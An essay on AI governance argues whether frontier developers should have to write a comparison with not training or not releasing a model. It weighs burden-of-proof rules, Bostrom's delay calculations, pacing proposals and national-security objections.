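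The best reply is in Amodei's essays. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks developers can make the risks very small by building carefully. If he is right, time spent on safeguards may do more good than time spent imagining the world without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Even if Amodei is right, the developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, though if that risk is tiny, the comparison with not training or not releasing the model should be short and easy to write.

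Comparing alternatives in writing can also expose weak reasons for a plan. In the 1980s the botanist Mary O'Brien worked with a small group in Oregon that proposed other ways to replant Douglas firs on logged federal land, where the Forest Service was spraying herbicides from the air. The spray killed red alders, which were helping the young firs. According to MarketBeat, the agency maintained that the effects on people and alders weren't a problem, until a court made it redo its analysis under NEPA.

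The story also shows the limits of this argument, because a court had to make the agency look again. An AI developer could publish a weak reason and face only criticism. But publishing a reason at least gives people a specific claim to check later. If a company writes that hospitals urgently need its model, reporters can ask a year later how many hospitals use it.

A third argument is that the people who bear the risk should learn what the company considered. Declining to use a model does not protect anyone from a pandemic it helps cause. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and a published comparison would give people something specific to respond to. Such responses can affect what organizations do. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes decisions to abandon harmful algorithms as usually following "calls from below".

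Opponents could reply that an alarmed public makes bad policy. Grace (2026) reports in *Live disagreements with people around me* that some people she knows think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god", though she does not think involving it is very dangerous. A more serious problem is that informing people does not give them the power to act. They would need time to object before training starts, and someone obliged to answer them.

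### Why the exercise might fail

The most obvious objection is that developers would write the answer they want. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises this objection to rules that would require a company to convince auditors with a safety case. He expects unprincipled judgments from the auditors and strong pressure to continue, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A comparison with not training would be even easier to slant, because it also involves guesses about benefits and rivals.

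Outside reviewers would help, but they would face the same pressure. A better reply is that the comparison does not have to certify safety. If regulators treat it only as a record of the company's reasons, it gives the company less protection from criticism. The public probably would not see it that way, since companies like to advertise their assessments.

The second objection is that inaction also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, many of which advanced AI might one day prevent. Suppose a new model would lead to treatments that prevent 1% of those deaths, or 1,700 a day. If holding the model back for six weeks delayed the treatments by the same amount of time, about 71,000 more people would die.

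The objection that delay would lead to deaths is a reason to write the comparison, because a developer should include those deaths in it. The developer should also be consistent about how long a pause would postpone both benefits and dangers. Lifland reports modeling in which a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If useful capabilities are postponed by about as much, the delay leads to between 3,400 and 5,100 deaths, not the 71,000 that would result from postponing them by the full six weeks.

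A third difficulty is that a general-purpose model isn't built to meet any single need. This objection follows from what such models are, though it doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate. The 2021 survey suggests a more workable question: "Under what conditions should a model be built?" A developer could answer by naming the main benefits it expects and what would change its mind, which is similar to what it already has to tell investors.

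Others worry that delay would favor less careful developers. Amodei has argued that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. But a duty to weigh not training or not releasing a model need not cause much delay if staff do the work while they are still testing small models. The duty would also apply to every developer in a government's jurisdiction, so no domestic rival would gain an advantage. Foreign rivals might gain a little, depending partly on how much they rely on copying American models.

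The last objection is that the predictions are too uncertain to compare. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that people rarely accept devastating losses now for benefits in the distant future, because nobody can confidently forecast that far ahead. This is a good argument against an assessment that depends on the year 3000, but a weaker one against a five-year comparison, which is closer to the forecasts companies use to raise money. Amodei, as quoted by Lawfare, answers that people still have to plan as well as they can despite the uncertainty. He adds that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find that there is none. A no-action analysis should likewise be able to come out in favor of the model.

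The objections are better arguments against trusting a developer's comparison than against requiring one. The developer's forecasts of benefits, rivals and harm would often be poor, but it will rely on them even if it doesn't write them down.

### Should developers have to justify going ahead?

The burden of justification matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers propose 100 models, and honest assessments give these results:

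| What the evidence shows | Models | If critics must prove harm | If developers must justify going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly more good than harm | 30 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Clearly more harm than good | 10 | Stop | Stop |
| Unclear | 60 | Go ahead | Stop |

Given the same evidence, developers build 90 of the models under one rule and 30 under the other. So changing the rule is a much bigger step than requiring a comparison.

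*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI developers should bear the burden of proof. It relies on Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Weeramantry thought a state threatening irreversible damage should have to prove its activity safe, because that state may hold most of the information. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does.

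That is a strong reason to make developers produce the evidence, but a weaker reason to stop them whenever the evidence is unclear, because the developer of a new kind of model may not know the answer either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a milder reading, under which governments may impose restrictions when there is uncertainty but don't have to.

Some proposals would apply the burden of proof before training. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing must enter a certification process before it trains the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that outside auditors or regulators might eventually have to approve risky training runs. Both would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, whereas the EU's habitats test also requires a project's developer to show that the public needs the project.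 Companies don't normally have to prove that anyone needs their products, so requiring AI developers to do so would be hard to defend except for unusually dangerous models.

Even requiring developers to prove safety might block every model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that such a model is safe. If so, reviewers would have to either refuse all such models or approve some on poor evidence. Anyone who favors the stronger duty should say whether they would accept a halt, because strictly enforcing that duty could amount to one.

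David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability avoids having to decide unclear cases in advance, since courts rule after seeing what happens. Amodei wants to keep liability but add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. They have a better argument than Sacks when it comes to harms that a company could never pay for.

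### Does inaction deserve to be the default?

People who want developers to prove their case often appeal to the precautionary principle. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper about the legal status of AI systems, sets out three conditions for applying it. The science about a possible harm must be uncertain, the harm must be serious or irreversible, and "inaction" must carry more risk than proportionate preventive measures.

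Inaction in that definition means a government failing to regulate, so AI development continues, whereas no action in an environmental assessment means the project doesn't go ahead. A preference for "inaction" can therefore favor either developing AI or holding back, depending on whose inaction is meant. The third condition also requires a comparison, so even this version of the principle doesn't automatically favor holding back.

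Legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that if the precautionary principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both building a risky technology and doing without it, because people may die either way. Philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a partial answer in 2006. He would reserve the principle for cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option already gives them. The first two conditions fit frontier AI fairly well, but the third is much more doubtful, since someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains.

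Bostrom turns that thought into a calculation. Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing aging, but with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%.

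The 97% figure does not mean such a risk would be acceptable. The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, and it counts giving up a normal lifespan for a small chance of a very long one as a good trade. A commenter defending the paper on LessWrong, under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, describes this focus on existing people as one part of a fuller ethics and agrees that people also want the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

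The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching. Waiting changes the result, as Bostrom goes on to show. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes the trade-off in waiting, which exposes people to the ordinary dangers of life for longer but gives them more time to make the launch safer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.5 in every 1,000 people die each year. If a launch today carries a 20% risk, 800 of every 1,000 people can expect to survive it. If everyone waits a year, about 992 are still alive, and more than 800 of them can expect to survive the launch if the risk has fallen below about 19.4%. So a year's delay could save lives even if it made the launch only slightly safer, but a long delay with little progress would lead to more deaths.

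In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually under ten years, and he often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His calculations are about superintelligence, so a company can't cite their figure of 1,400 years of life as a benefit of its next chatbot.

Treating inaction as the default is also a problem because people tend to prefer whatever already exists. In experiments published in 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people chose an option more often when it was labeled the status quo. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" to detect this bias. Under the test, someone who thinks that either more or less of something would be bad should explain why the present amount is right.

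Suppose an executive thinks that slowing AI progress by a fifth would be a disaster and that speeding it up by a fifth would be reckless. Under the test, the executive has to explain why the present speed, which depends on things like chip supply and investors' moods, is the best one. The test doesn't favor holding back. If a company's status quo is a steady series of releases, bias toward it may make the next release look more natural than it should.

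There may also be a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. The 2021 survey says that it "matters very much" whether we build the bad model or someone else does, and cites the philosopher Bernard Williams. In 1973 Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and speed up the work. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George would be acting against his deepest commitments.

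AI companies that consider themselves more careful than their rivals are in George's position. Under the substitution formula, a catastrophe caused by their model is as bad as one caused by a rival's. The victims would probably agree, but an engineer might still reasonably refuse to build the model.

The most practical reason to favor holding back is that it's usually easier to undo than going ahead, but people disagree about whether that is true of AI as a whole. Grace thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, since nobody is likely to forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that progress depends on an enormous flow of investment that would be hard to restart. This is a good reason to be careful about a worldwide halt, but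 a much weaker reason for one company not to skip or postpone one model while its existing products keep earning money.

### Those who would halt, slow down or carry on

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, including the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reads them as accepting that people might build superintelligence after a very long delay. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Such a ban would put the burden of justification on whoever wants to proceed.

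Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his organization, the AI Futures Project, called in July for delaying superintelligence to 2040. For people with these views, requiring each company to write a comparison would be far too weak.

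A second group wants to go slower without stopping. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his September call to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement signed by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

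But this group has not agreed on what pacing means. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says that "no one knows" how it would work in practice. Leicht sees it as choosing a speed and adjusting it, and he thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A no-action analysis would suit this group best because they need a way to decide when to slow down, and comparing going ahead now with waiting would help.

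Others oppose new restraints. Trump said in September that guardrails were possible, but he blamed the calls for them on "negative forces" raising things he said would not happen. He presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow themselves down, as long as they stopped asking for something in return.

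Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord includes four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Companies could add a no-action analysis to their audits under the accord without a new law, but they could also drop the analysis at any time.

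### Would national security always override the case for waiting?

Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help address the risks. Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By that estimate, a six-week delay to the leading US models would use up 15% to 23% of the lead if China didn't slow down too.

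The weaker duty would need no national security exception, because the developer could go ahead anyway. Under an overriding public interest test, national security could decide every case. Officials who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything would approve any model that might help their country win. Lawmakers could also write that belief into the test, much as the EU wrote into law a presumption that renewable energy projects are in the overriding public interest.

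Critics of the competition argument see the danger differently. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, argues that the two countries should treat AI safety as a shared priority. He is not a neutral source, since he sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. The two governments have made a start by agreeing in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

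Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, accept that the race matters but argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and they can steal algorithms and weights. If the American models were less capable, there would be less to copy. A delay would still shrink the American lead, since Chinese companies also do their own research, but by less than the length of the delay.

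So that appeals to national security don't decide every case, the test could require a developer to explain how this model would help and why the model must be released as well as trained. A model that finds flaws in military software can do that job on a few secure computers. Selling access to everyone may bring in money for the next model, but it also lets foreign competitors train their own models on this one's outputs. National security could then be a good reason to train the model without releasing it.
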